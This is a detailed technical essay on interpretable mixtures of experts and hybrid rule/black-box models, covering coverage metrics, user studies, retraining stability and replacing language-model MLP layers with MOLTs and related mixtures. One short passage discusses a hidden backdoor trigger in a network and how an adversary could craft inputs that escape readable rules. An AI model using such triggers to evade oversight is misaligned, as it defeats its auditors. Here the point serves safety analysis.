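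Ferry and colleagues also explain why a hybrid might predict better than a black box alone. If a model assigns "yes" or "no" to each of 36 cells in a square, there are 2³⁶ possible models. Merging the 16 middle cells into four larger ones leaves only 2²⁴, so a model has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. If the correct answer is the same throughout each larger cell, merging doesn't reduce accuracy. They derive a bound on the error that is lowest at an intermediate coverage, but warn that it is too loose to determine the best coverage in practice.

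Schwartz and colleagues extended the idea to decision trees. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then decides, for each leaf, whether to keep the leaf's answer or defer to the black box. Suppose 100 training examples reach a leaf. The leaf's most common answer is wrong for 20 of them, and the black box is wrong for 8. If λ, the penalty for each deferred example, is 0.1, deferring gives a total penalty of 8 + 0.1 × 100 = 18. This is less than the leaf's 20 errors, so the tree defers. If λ is 0.15, the total is 23 and the leaf keeps its answer.

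This method grows the tree without using the black box, but it did about as well as two elaborate methods that take the black box into account. The average errors of the three methods on 15 datasets were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to the black box being about equally accurate everywhere, so that any region where the tree does badly is a good one to defer to the black box. The elaborate methods did better on artificial data where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

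They also tried a tree on the bird photographs, using concepts as inputs. With at most eight tests per prediction, it covered 57% of the images and matched the accuracy of a concept-based model whose final stage was a neural network with 60,000 parameters. That is much lower coverage than the 90% to 95% that Ghosh and colleagues report for birds, but a person can read both the tree's answers and its decisions to defer. The coverage figures are hard to compare because an eight-test path counts as readable in one system and a rule with 80 concepts counts as readable in the other. In both systems, a neural network still detects the concepts.

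### When the dangerous inputs are the hard ones

Coverage is an average that weights every input equally. In the credit-card data that Ismail and colleagues used, 0.172% of the transactions are fraudulent, so a hybrid could cover 99.8% of the transactions and none of the frauds. If simple rules have trouble recognising fraud, training will tend towards this result, because sending every fraud to the black box adds only 0.00172λ to the penalty.

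The income rules of Wang and Lin show the same pattern in a less dangerous setting. Both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. The rules cover 71.6% of predictions overall but none of the high-income ones. If a system for detecting failures or malicious activity had the same pattern, it would raise every alarm without an explanation, even though it could explain most of its negative predictions.

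A designer can measure coverage separately for dangerous cases and set a separate target for them. But this requires enough labelled examples of such cases, which may not exist for the rarest kinds. Meeting that target will also lower accuracy if the readable experts can't predict these cases.

Defenders of hybrids can reply that knowing which inputs fall outside the readable part is useful in itself. An operator can send those inputs to a person, refuse to act on them or examine them later. Methods for "learning to defer" already train models to pass uncertain cases to human experts, though they don't require the decision to defer to be readable. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the cases sent to the network could reveal anomalies in the data, such as the start of a pandemic.

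An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives this reply some support. Their last two experts handle the hardest of the covered images. When the team replaced 20 detected concepts with the correct values on those images alone, the accuracy of the experts for the transformer bird classifier rose from 91% to 96%. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so real reviewers, who make mistakes, would probably achieve less. Human review also becomes expensive at scale, since a system that handles a million cases a day with 95% coverage would leave 50,000 a day for people to check.

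The reply also depends on the system recognising a dangerous input as hard. A rule tests only a few features, so it will cover an input that looks ordinary on those features even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then be wrong, but a person can read the rule in advance and see which inputs it would get wrong.

A readable boundary also helps with Filan's aim of ruling out bad behaviour on future inputs. If the rules apply directly to the original inputs, the network has no influence on the output for any input they cover. A hidden trigger in the network, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Filan's example, could then affect only the remaining inputs. A neural selector does not guarantee this, because the trigger might change the routing. But someone who wants to reach the network can also read the rules and construct an input that none of them covers.

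## Reading a fitted mixture: people and repeated training

Readable rules help only people who read them correctly, and how much they need to read depends on their question. In Ismail and colleagues' store-sales model with 20 linear experts and a linear gate, some questions can be answered without reading all 1,640 coefficients.

| Question | Coefficients to read, with constants |
| --- | --- |
| How did the selected expert compute this prediction? | 31 |
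| Why did the gate prefer that expert to one particular rival? | 51 |
| Which of the 20 experts does the gate select? | 1,020 |
| How does the model treat any input? | 1,640 |

Someone who trusts the software to report which expert it used needs only the 31 coefficients. Checking the gate's choice takes far more work and includes checking the past errors that the gate receives, which requires running all 20 experts on earlier data. Even an expert that the gate never selects can influence which formula applies, because its past errors are among the gate's inputs.

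These counts show how much work reading takes, but only experiments can show how well people do it.

### IME's user study

Ismail and colleagues asked 15 people to predict whether a model's sales forecast would increase, decrease or stay the same when its inputs changed. For each example, participants saw two lists of 30 numbers. One held the coefficients of the linear expert that IME had selected, and the other held SHAP values for a neural network's forecast. SHAP is a post hoc method that estimates how much each input's value raises or lowers a prediction relative to the average.

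Across 77 samples, participants predicted IME's response correctly 69% of the time and the neural network's 42%. When asked which explanation they trusted more, they chose IME's in 87% of cases, SHAP's in 6.5%, and neither in the rest. Ismail and colleagues conclude that people understand IME's explanations easily and find them trustworthy.

The instructions put SHAP at a disadvantage. Participants were told that a positive number means sales rise as the input rises, which is true of a linear expert's coefficients but not of SHAP values. Suppose a model subtracts 500 from a flat's price for every year of the building's age, and the average building is 40 years old. For a 10-year-old building, the SHAP value for age is −500 × (10 − 40), or +15,000, because it is newer than average. Another year of age would still lower the price. A participant who followed the instructions would answer "increase"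 and be wrong, although the SHAP value is correct.

The printed example may contain a case like this. One explanation gives the number of customers a weight of 1.18 and the other −0.82. If the second is the SHAP value, as the order in the paper suggests, it could just mean that 712 customers was fewer than usual. The low score for SHAP is also consistent with this. A neural network's output usually changes at least slightly when an input changes, so "no change" should rarely be right, and someone guessing between the other two answers would score about 50%.

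The two explanations also described different models. IME's explanations came from the version with a linear gate, whose error on store sales was nearly three times the network's. Ismail and colleagues showed only examples that both models predicted correctly, so participants never had to decide whether to trust IME on a case it got wrong. Someone choosing between the two models would need to know about those cases.

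Even the 69% is lower than one might expect, because the sign of a coefficient gives the answer as long as the gate keeps the same expert. Some errors may have come from what participants were shown. The printed list rounds five weights to 0.00, which could hide a small increase or decrease. Participants saw the expert's formula but not the gate's, so they could not predict a switch to another expert. The study is also small, with about five samples per person. It suggests that people can often read a direction from a linear formula, but it is weak evidence that linear experts explain a model better than SHAP does.

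### Does seeing the coefficients help?

A fairer test keeps the predictions the same and changes only what people see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or a black box. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed on all but one of them.

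In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. They guessed best when they could see the coefficients of the two-input model. In a pilot study, people who had seen this model also made price estimates closer to its predictions before seeing them, perhaps because they had learned that it adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But in the two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even compared with those who saw a black box. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though the result was the same in both experiments.

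Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-input black box. On average, people would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who saw a black box. The result was the same when the researchers divided the prices by ten to match those elsewhere in the United States.

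In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because they had so much to look at in the coefficients. The effect of the warning fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

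The researchers themselves used the same coefficients to design the unusual apartments, after noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. This suggests that a readable formula is more useful for finding failures before deployment, as Filan proposes, than for making one decision after another with the model.

These experiments used one kind of model, one task and participants without special training, so the results may not hold for an engineer or a doctor. They still suggest that people would struggle to follow large linear experts. Each store-sales expert has 30 inputs, almost four times as many as the model that people found hardest to predict. The six experts that Folino and colleagues printed for sepsis patients have four inputs each, which is closer to the size that worked well. But a reader of that model also has to follow the gate, and none of these experiments tested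 how well people can do that.

### Experts that read named groups of inputs

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, shorten the explanation by not showing formulas at all. Their experts are neural networks, but each reads only one group of inputs that people have defined. To predict whether a student will pass an online course, for example, one expert might read measures of effort and another measures of regularity. The prediction is

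Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th group of inputs, fᵢ is its expert and G(x)ᵢ is its weight. During training every group has some weight, but for a prediction the gate sets most of the weights to zero. The explanation lists the groups that remain and their weights.

In a simpler version called feature gating, the gate picks individual inputs instead of groups, and a black box makes the prediction from those inputs. On the student data, the gate picked only about 10% of the 45 inputs for each student.

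Swamy and colleagues write that their models can show a user that a prediction was made "because and only because" of the active categories. This claim is too strong. The gate is a neural network that takes every input, so inputs outside the active categories can still influence which categories are active.

To find out which explanations people prefer, Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of predictions for four students on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations came from the researchers' two designs and two earlier models, NAM and SENN. NAM uses one small network per input and adds up the results. SENN learns its own concepts and uses them to explain its predictions.

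| Criterion | NAM | SENN | Mixture with named groups | Feature gating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps give the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Detailed enough | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| No unnecessary detail | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
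| Weighted average | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Swamy and colleagues conclude that people prefer InterpretCC's explanations, but this is mainly true of feature gating, which is not a mixture of experts. The mixture's average rating is only 0.03 above SENN's, and teachers rated it lower than SENN for judging trust and for detail. The teachers seem to have found a short list of specific measures more useful than a weighted list of groups.

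The study measured teachers' preferences, which may not reflect understanding. In the first apartment experiment, people felt slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, but they did not rely on it more. Swamy and colleagues also had to rework the NAM and SENN explanations for readers without technical training, and they acknowledge that the presentation could have affected the ratings.

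### Would a second training run find the same experts?

If a team studies a mixture and then retrains it on the same data from a different random start, the team's findings still apply only if training finds essentially the same experts and gate. This depends partly on identifiability, meaning that the data determine a single set of experts and gate, up to relabelling.

Relabelling itself is harmless. Expert 3 in one run may be Expert 7 in the next, and 20 experts can be numbered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways without changing any prediction. A gate that turns scores into weights with exponentials has another harmless ambiguity, because adding the same amount t to every score leaves the weights unchanged:

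e^(sⱼ + t) / Σₖ e^(sₖ + t) = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

Here t can be any weighted sum of the inputs, so adding the same set of coefficients to every expert's score does not change the gate. Chatterjee and colleagues remove this freedom by normalizing the coefficients, which leaves one fewer set than there are experts. In the store-sales gate, that would leave 969 of the 1,020 coefficients.

This ambiguity can mislead someone who reads the gate's coefficients one at a time. In the printed electricity model, the coefficient on x₃ is 0.90 in Expert 1's score and 0.08 in Expert 2's. Both are positive, so a high x₃ seems to favour both experts. Subtracting 0.90 from each gives 0 and −0.82. The gate makes the same choices as before, because only the difference of 0.82 affects them, but a high x₃ now seems to count against Expert 2.

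Inputs that rise and fall together, like the past errors in that model's gate, cause a similar problem inside the experts. Chatterjee and colleagues rule out exact duplicate inputs in their theory, but real data often contain near-duplicates, whose coefficients can change a lot between runs.

Two runs can also use different numbers of experts. Ismail and colleagues trained three experts on an artificial time series whose pattern changed over time. The model used all three with a linear gate, but with a neural gate it detected the changes using only two. The data don't constrain the formula of an expert that handles no examples, so there is no point in reading it.

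Chatterjee and colleagues often found that a single expert handled all the data. They say this can mean either that training went wrong or that the data need only one simple model, and that telling these apart is an open problem. They repeated each experiment ten times but started the gate from the same point each time, so the repeats don't show whether a different start would give the same experts.

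Their average usage figures don't settle this either. On the breast-cancer data, the tree handled 53% of the examples on average and the quadratic expert almost all the rest. The two experts may have shared the examples in every run, or the tree may have handled everything in about half the runs and the quadratic expert everything in the others.

### Equal accuracy, different explanations

The most serious problem for a reader is two runs that predict equally well but divide the data differently. Suppose the quantity to predict is the product x₁x₂, where both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the mixture has two linear experts with hard routing. One solution divides the data by the sign of x₁:

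- if x₁ is positive, predict 0.5x₂;
- if x₁ is negative, predict −0.5x₂.

The other solution divides the data by the sign of x₂ and predicts 0.5x₁ or −0.5x₁. Both account for exactly 75% of the variation in the product, and by symmetry the data favour neither. The random start or chance differences in the sample would determine which one training finds.

The two solutions give contradictory explanations. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, where the true value is 0.48, the first predicts 0.30 and gives x₁ a coefficient of zero. The second predicts 0.40 and gives x₂ a coefficient of zero. Someone who read only the selected expert would conclude from one run that x₁ doesn't matter here, and from the other that x₂ doesn't.

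The student data of Swamy and colleagues show that accuracy can give little evidence about which division of the inputs is right. They grouped the inputs in three ways: by the research papers the inputs came from, by patterns of learning, and by asking the language model GPT-4. On the course that the teachers saw, the three mixtures scored 82.4%, 82.3% and 84.9%, and the spread between runs was larger than these differences. Yet the groupings support different explanations of why a student is likely to fail. On another course, the first grouping scored about 12 points below the other two, so the data can sometimes rule a division out.

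An unstable explanation can still be faithful to the model that produced it, but the reader can't treat the division as a discovery about students or shops. Instability also makes more work for the reader. A company that retrains its store-sales model every month might have to read 1,640 new coefficients each time.

### How slowly data can pin down linear experts

More data should reduce the differences between runs caused by chance in the sample, but the improvement can be extremely slow. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2024) studies mixtures with a softmax gate, trained to minimize the squared error of the blended prediction. For linear and other polynomial experts with bounded inputs, it finds that the error in the estimated experts can shrink more slowly than any power of the number of examples n, possibly only as fast as 1/log(n).

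For comparison, an error that shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate in statistics, halves when the number of examples quadruples. An error that shrinks as 1/log(n) halves only when the number of examples is squared. Someone with 1,000 examples would need a million to halve the error, and a trillion to halve it again.

The cause is an interaction between the gate and the experts. With one input, an expert's contribution before normalization is F = e^(vx)(ax + b), where v is the gate's coefficient and a and b are the expert's slope and constant. Calculus gives

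∂²F/∂v∂b = x e^(vx) = ∂F/∂a

so changing v and b together can have the same effect as changing a. In other words, a gate that varies with the input can imitate a slope that belongs to an expert.

In an extreme example, one expert always outputs 10, another always outputs −10, and the gate gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2x)). For x between −1 and 1, the blended output is within 0.004 of x. If the experts output 100 and −100 instead, and the 0.2 becomes 0.02, the output is even closer to x. A single linear expert, f(x) = x, outputs exactly x without a gate. With ordinary noise in the data, these three models would be hard to tell apart by the squared error of their final outputs, although their experts are very different.

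But the slow rate depends on how the mixture is trained. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* notes that earlier work found much faster, polynomial rates for linear experts in a probabilistic model, where each answer comes from one of the experts plus noise. Such training would reject the experts in the example, because outputs of 10 and −10 are both far from every answer between −1 and 1. The error measure of Jacobs and colleagues, which IME also uses, works this way. The slow rate is therefore a concern for mixtures trained only on their blended output, and it may not apply to IME.

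The paper also concludes that, in the least-squares setting, estimates of non-linear experts converge much faster as the sample grows than estimates of linear experts, which are the easiest to read.

### An expert with the wrong formula

Researchers can check whether a mixture's formulas are right by training it on data generated from known formulas. Ismail and colleagues created artificial data with three inputs, where the answer equalled x₁ in one part of the data, x₂ in another and x₃ in the third. They trained IME with three linear experts, once with a linear gate and once with a neural one. Both gates divided the data almost correctly, with each expert receiving most of the examples from a different part.

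With the linear gate, the formulas were also close to ideal, and each expert gave the most weight to the input that determined its answers. With the neural gate, Expert 1 gave the most weight to x₂, although most of its examples came from the part where the answer was x₁. Anyone who relied on that formula would have named the wrong input as the main cause.

Ismail and colleagues present this as an advantage of readable experts, since a developer could spot the faulty expert and replace it or reduce its influence. But they knew it was faulty only because they had made the data themselves. With store sales, nobody knows which inputs should matter for which examples, and a wrong formula might look reasonable. They don't explain why the error occurred, and one example can't show that neural gates cause such errors in general.

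### Checks for users

Someone who plans to rely on a mixture's explanations can test several of these problems directly:

1. Train the model at least five or ten times from different random starts, then again on random samples of the data. Ismail and colleagues report how much IME's error varies on store sales, but not whether the experts stay the same, and a stable error can hide unstable experts.
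2. For many pairs of examples, check whether two runs agree on putting the pair under the same expert or under different ones. This ignores how the experts are numbered. The result needs comparing with chance, because two unrelated divisions into 20 equal groups already agree on about 90% of pairs.
3. Compare the coefficients that different runs apply to the same example. If an input's coefficient changes sign between runs, it shouldn't be used as evidence about the world, however clear it looks in any one run.
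4. Count the examples each expert handles, and train a version with fewer experts. An expert with 31 coefficients and 40 examples has probably learned a good deal of noise. If a single expert predicts as well as the mixture, there is no need for a gate.
5. Create artificial answers from known formulas, using the real inputs, and see whether training recovers those formulas. Success doesn't guarantee that the real experts are right, but failure is a good reason to distrust them.
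6. Ask the people who will use the model to predict its output on new cases, including some near the gate's boundaries and some where the model is badly wrong. One group should see the formulas and another only the predictions, with the same model behind both.

If the runs disagree, the team can look for a smaller, more stable model or report only the patterns that most runs share. When retraining a model already in use, the team can start from the previous experts instead of random ones. This makes it more likely that people's knowledge of the old model still applies, but it doesn't make the original division any more correct.

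## Replacing a language model's layers with mixtures of linear maps

In a mixture of linear experts that predicts store sales, each coefficient applies to a familiar input, such as a promotion or the day of the week. Researchers have also built such mixtures inside language models, where the inputs are long lists of numbers that nobody has named. Each mixture replaces one layer of an existing model, and the researchers hope that its parts will be easier to understand than the layer itself.

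### The layer to be replaced

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the vector has 768 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP layer then transforms each token's vector by itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that people can usually interpret an attention layer directly, because it computes a relation between tokens. The MLP layer is harder. It computes

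y = Dᵀφ(Eᵀx)

where x is the token's vector. In the smallest GPT-2, the matrix E produces 3,072 weighted sums of x, the non-linear function φ transforms each of them, and the matrix D combines the results into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The 3,072 values in between are the hidden units, or neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that one is active says little about the text.

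A transcoder is a layer that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It is much wider than the MLP layer, but most of its units are zero for any given token. The version in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and its training penalizes the total activation. Each unit, or feature, has a fixed vector, and the output is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Because only a few features are active for each token, each one tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron in the MLP layer.

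*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders, which imitate a layer, with sparse autoencoders, which break up the vectors at one point in a network. The test used a model built so that the true vectors in its MLP layer were known. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower, and its vectors matched the true ones more closely.

But a transcoder can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows this with the absolute value function and repeated data points. It adds that the mechanisms can differ only to a limited extent, because each transcoder replaces a single step of the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds a related problem in a variant whose features act on several layers at once. In a toy model,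 this variant replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps.

### From a lookup table to a rotation

In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described another weakness of transcoders in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They had used transcoders to study the company's Claude models, and found that transcoders "shatter" a computation into very many tiny pieces. When a model did addition, individual features represented single facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. A table of such facts can be accurate, but it doesn't show the rule that connects them. They expected that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an astronomical number of features.

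Their alternative, abbreviated MOLT, replaces the MLP layer with

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each term is a transform, which consists of a linear expert, the matrix UₜVₜ, and its weight, φ(eₜ·x − bₜ), which is zero for most tokens. This is soft mixing with a simple gate, except that the weights don't have to add up to one.

A transform can express the rule for addition, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ten digits sit around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Here x contains four numbers, two coordinates for the first digit's position on its circle and two for the second digit's position on another. Adding 9 then means rotating the first digit by 324 degrees. For 6 + 9, the rotation ends at 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

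A MOLT can do this with one transform for each value of the second digit. For the "add 9" transform, let eₜ be ten times the position of 9 on the second circle, and let bₜ be 9. If the second digit is 9, the score is 10 − 9 = 1. For its neighbours 8 and 0, the score is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, so a ReLU sets the weight to zero. The matrix rotates the first digit and ignores the second. Ten transforms handle all 100 pairs of digits, whereas a transcoder with one feature per pair needs 100 features.

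Earlier research suggests that language models represent numbers geometrically, in a way that lets simple transformations perform arithmetic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also uses rotation to explain why transforms may suit tasks governed by systematic operations.

In this example, the gate depends only on the second digit and the matrix acts only on the first, so the matrix gives the exact effect of changing the first digit. This separation is unusual, and the formula doesn't require it. If the gate and the matrix both depend on the same part of the input, the matrix alone can be misleading, as experts' coefficients can be in other soft mixtures.

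### Ranks and the sparsity penalty

Giving every transform a full matrix would require too many parameters. If the residual stream had 4,000 numbers, each matrix would have 16 million entries. Lindsey and colleagues therefore use low-rank matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. A matrix of rank r can be written as the product of a tall, narrow matrix U and a short, wide matrix V, which together have 2 × r × 4,000 entries. Rank 32 therefore takes 256,000 entries, and rank 512 takes about 4.1 million.

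The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512 there were 2 of rank 256, 4 of rank 128, 8 of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each rank had the same share of the parameters. Variable ranks did better than equal ranks with the same total number of parameters, though the team had not fully explored the options.

To keep most transforms inactive, training adds a penalty based on

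‖UₜVₜ‖ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ)

where ‖UₜVₜ‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, training could avoid the penalty by dividing every weight by 1,000 and multiplying every matrix by 1,000, which would leave the output unchanged.

### Results on Claude

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with matching numbers of parameters to imitate the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same number of active units per token, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Those transcoders had about 10 million features and 32 times as many parameters as the smallest runs. Their error seemed to be levelling off, though the team says poor tuning could explain that.

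This is a large gain in efficiency, but counting active units makes the MOLT look easier to understand than it is, because each transform is much bigger than a transcoder feature. A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r features. With the team's mix of sizes, the average rank is about 83, and high-rank transforms are active more often than others. Fifty active transforms would therefore typically contain as many parameters as more than 4,000 active features.

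The team also checked whether each replacement responds to small changes in its input as the original layer does. They compared Jacobians, which are tables of the slope of every output with respect to every input. At the same number of active units, the MOLTs' Jacobians matched the original's much better than the transcoders' did, and larger transcoders seemed to match worse than smaller ones. The team had not yet run this test on Haiku, so they used an 18-layer model from earlier work by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025).

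The transcoders match poorly because they respond to changes in far fewer input directions than a real MLP layer does. If 50 features are active in a model whose vectors have 768 numbers, the transcoder's output depends on only 50 weighted sums of those numbers, so small changes to the input have no effect in at least 718 independent directions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) discusses the same limitation and studies skip transcoders, which add one linear map that is always active.

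A closer match to the layer's Jacobian is evidence that the mixture as a whole behaves like the layer, but not that the layer contains the experts' particular transforms, since different sets of experts can add up to nearly the same function.

### What stayed unreadable

Understanding a transform requires knowing when it is active and what it does. Lindsey and colleagues made more progress on the first. They looked at text that activates each transform and found patterns about as clear as those for transcoder features. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. These judgments are qualitative, and they did not report a score.

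The team found it harder to establish what each transform does. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream just before and just after the MOLT to get features that people can often name. For each transform, they calculated how strongly each feature before the MOLT affects each feature after it, and looked at the strongest pairs. The results were difficult to interpret, and they suspect the cause is interference, where features have non-zero effects on one another that play no real part in the computation.

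Interference is hard to avoid when the table has far more effects than training has numbers to adjust. If the stream has 4,000 numbers, the factors U and V of a rank-32 matrix have 256,000 entries in total. With 10,000 features on each side, the table has 100 million effects, so training can't set most of them independently.

The team had more success with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another while a model processes a single text. They labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed understandable computations. But many connections passed through transforms that were active on common words such as "is" or "Assistant", so their labels were little help in explaining the connections. In another case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform's label added no information.

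Lindsey and colleagues call their work preliminary and say that more is needed before anyone can conclude that MOLTs are strictly better than transcoders.

### Thousands of experts that share one matrix

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method at about the same time, called Mixture of Decoders. It computes

y = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz, with z = φ(Eᵀx)

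where the gate gives non-zero weights aₙ to only a few experts. The experts are linear in z, the layer's hidden units, and not in x, the layer's input. A non-linear step comes before any expert, so even with fixed gate weights the output is not a linear function of the token's vector. In a MOLT, by contrast, each matrix applies directly to x.

For the smallest GPT-2, the method uses 21,490 experts. Separate matrices for all of them would need about 51 billion parameters for this one layer. Oldfield and colleagues instead build every expert from a shared matrix D:

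Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Here cₙ is a list of 768 numbers, one for each output, and diag(cₙ) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal. All experts share the output of D, and expert n multiplies each number in it by the corresponding number in cₙ. The whole layer then has 37.7 million parameters.

Suppose the common output has three numbers, 4, −2 and 1. One active expert has a weight of 2 and the factors 1, 0.5 and −1. The other has a weight of 1 and the factors 0.5, 2 and 1. The combined factors are 2.5, 3 and −1, so the layer outputs 10, −6 and −1. The sum over experts always reduces to this kind of single rescaling:

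y = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where ∗ multiplies the two lists number by number.

Oldfield and colleagues prove that each expert has the same rank as D, provided none of the expert's factors is zero. Dividing by the factors reverses the multiplication, so no information is lost. The experts' average rank was 99% of the maximum in the trained layers. But full rank doesn't make the experts independent of one another. An expert can strengthen, weaken or reverse an output of D, but it can't compute that output from a different combination of hidden units.

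### Accuracy, probing and steering

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for four models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), two sizes of Pythia (410 million and 1.4 billion), and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They put each replacement into its model and measured how well the model still predicted text. Models predicted text better with Mixture of Decoders layers than with transcoders or skip transcoders that had as many parameters or slightly more, especially when few units were active. Mixture of Decoders also imitated the original layer with up to ten times less error.

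The team also compared the text the models generated. Given "British Columbia takes in", the original 410-million-parameter Pythia continued with "$1.5 billion from the sale of its oil and gas reserves". It generated the same words with a Mixture of Decoders in place, but generated "the world" with a transcoder.

Accuracy barely depended on the number of active experts, which is a reason for caution. The new layer has as many hidden units as the original, and they don't have to be sparse. If a single expert were always active with a constant weight, and all its factors were 1, the new layer would be an ordinary MLP layer. It could then copy the original perfectly and be just as hard to interpret. It would still be extremely sparse as measured by the number of active experts, because that number, as with the ten digit experts, leaves out the part of the model that does the computation.

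The trained layers partly resemble this case. Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert usually learned a common transformation for all tokens, while the others handled what was specific to each token. Initial tests suggest that training can avoid such a shared expert with a small loss of accuracy, but every expert would still use all the hidden units.

The team ran two sets of tests to see whether the experts specialize. In probing, they checked whether the gate's score for a single expert could identify a known property of a text, such as whether a news story was about sport. The experts were competitive with transcoder features on 24 tasks using whole texts and 10 using individual tokens. These results are evidence about when an expert is active, and they do not depend on reading the expert's matrix.

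To test steering, the team amplified 100 experts, one at a time, while the model continued the words "Let's talk about". Two language models rated the resulting texts for a shared theme and for fluency, and the method again did about as well as transcoders. Amplifying an expert can therefore have a recognisable effect, but a person finds out what it is by running the model, not by reading the coefficients.

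Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower roles that are easier to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues found that lowering the rank of the experts in a related design made them imitate the original layer noticeably less accurately, though still more accurately than a transcoder. Both could be right, since one claim is about interpretability and the other about accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues say more work is needed to compare the methods.

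No direct follow-up to either method seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the Anthropic team's feed, lists no later post with MOLT in its title up to July of that year. Among work that takes other approaches, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks up the model's original weights. When its method replaced all four MLP layers of a small model, the model's predictions degraded less than with transcoders at the same sparsity. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) trains models with very small linear experts from the start.

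### Do trained layers already contain mixtures?

It would be more natural to describe an MLP layer as a mixture if the layer already worked like one. The MLP layers in many recent models can be read this way, because one set of weights computes a multiplier for each hidden unit. *DECO* (2026) describes those multipliers as a gate and the units as experts. But this description doesn't simplify the layer if most units are active for every token.

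In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) proposes that a sparse mixture can closely approximate the MLP layers of trained language models, with far fewer active neurons than the layers have. He argues that this depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they follow a bell curve that is equally wide in all d directions, he proves that a mixture with fewer than d/2 neurons active at once can't even copy its input accurately, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is enormous. With any one combination active, the output depends on fewer than half the directions, so information about the others is lost. The proof assumes that the active experts have equal weight.

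The result reverses if each input is a combination of only k vectors from a large dictionary of vectors nearly at right angles to one another. Research with sparse autoencoders suggests that a language model's internal vectors roughly have this structure. A mixture with one linear expert per dictionary vector can then approximate any linear map with only k experts active. In the simplest case, where each input lies along one of d axes, a mixture needs one active neuron to copy the input, while an ordinary layer needs d. Boix-Adsera extends the proof to some non-linear functions.

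To test the idea, he trained small replacements for the middle MLP layer of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Some were ordinary but narrower MLP layers. Others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts, each a single neuron, plus a small ordinary layer that was always active. On vectors from real text, the mixtures were more accurate with the same number of active neurons, and in some cases matched the ordinary layers with an eighth as many. On random vectors with the same average and covariance, they had almost no advantage. This control makes the result convincing because it shows that the mixtures' advantage depends on something specific to the model's own vectors.

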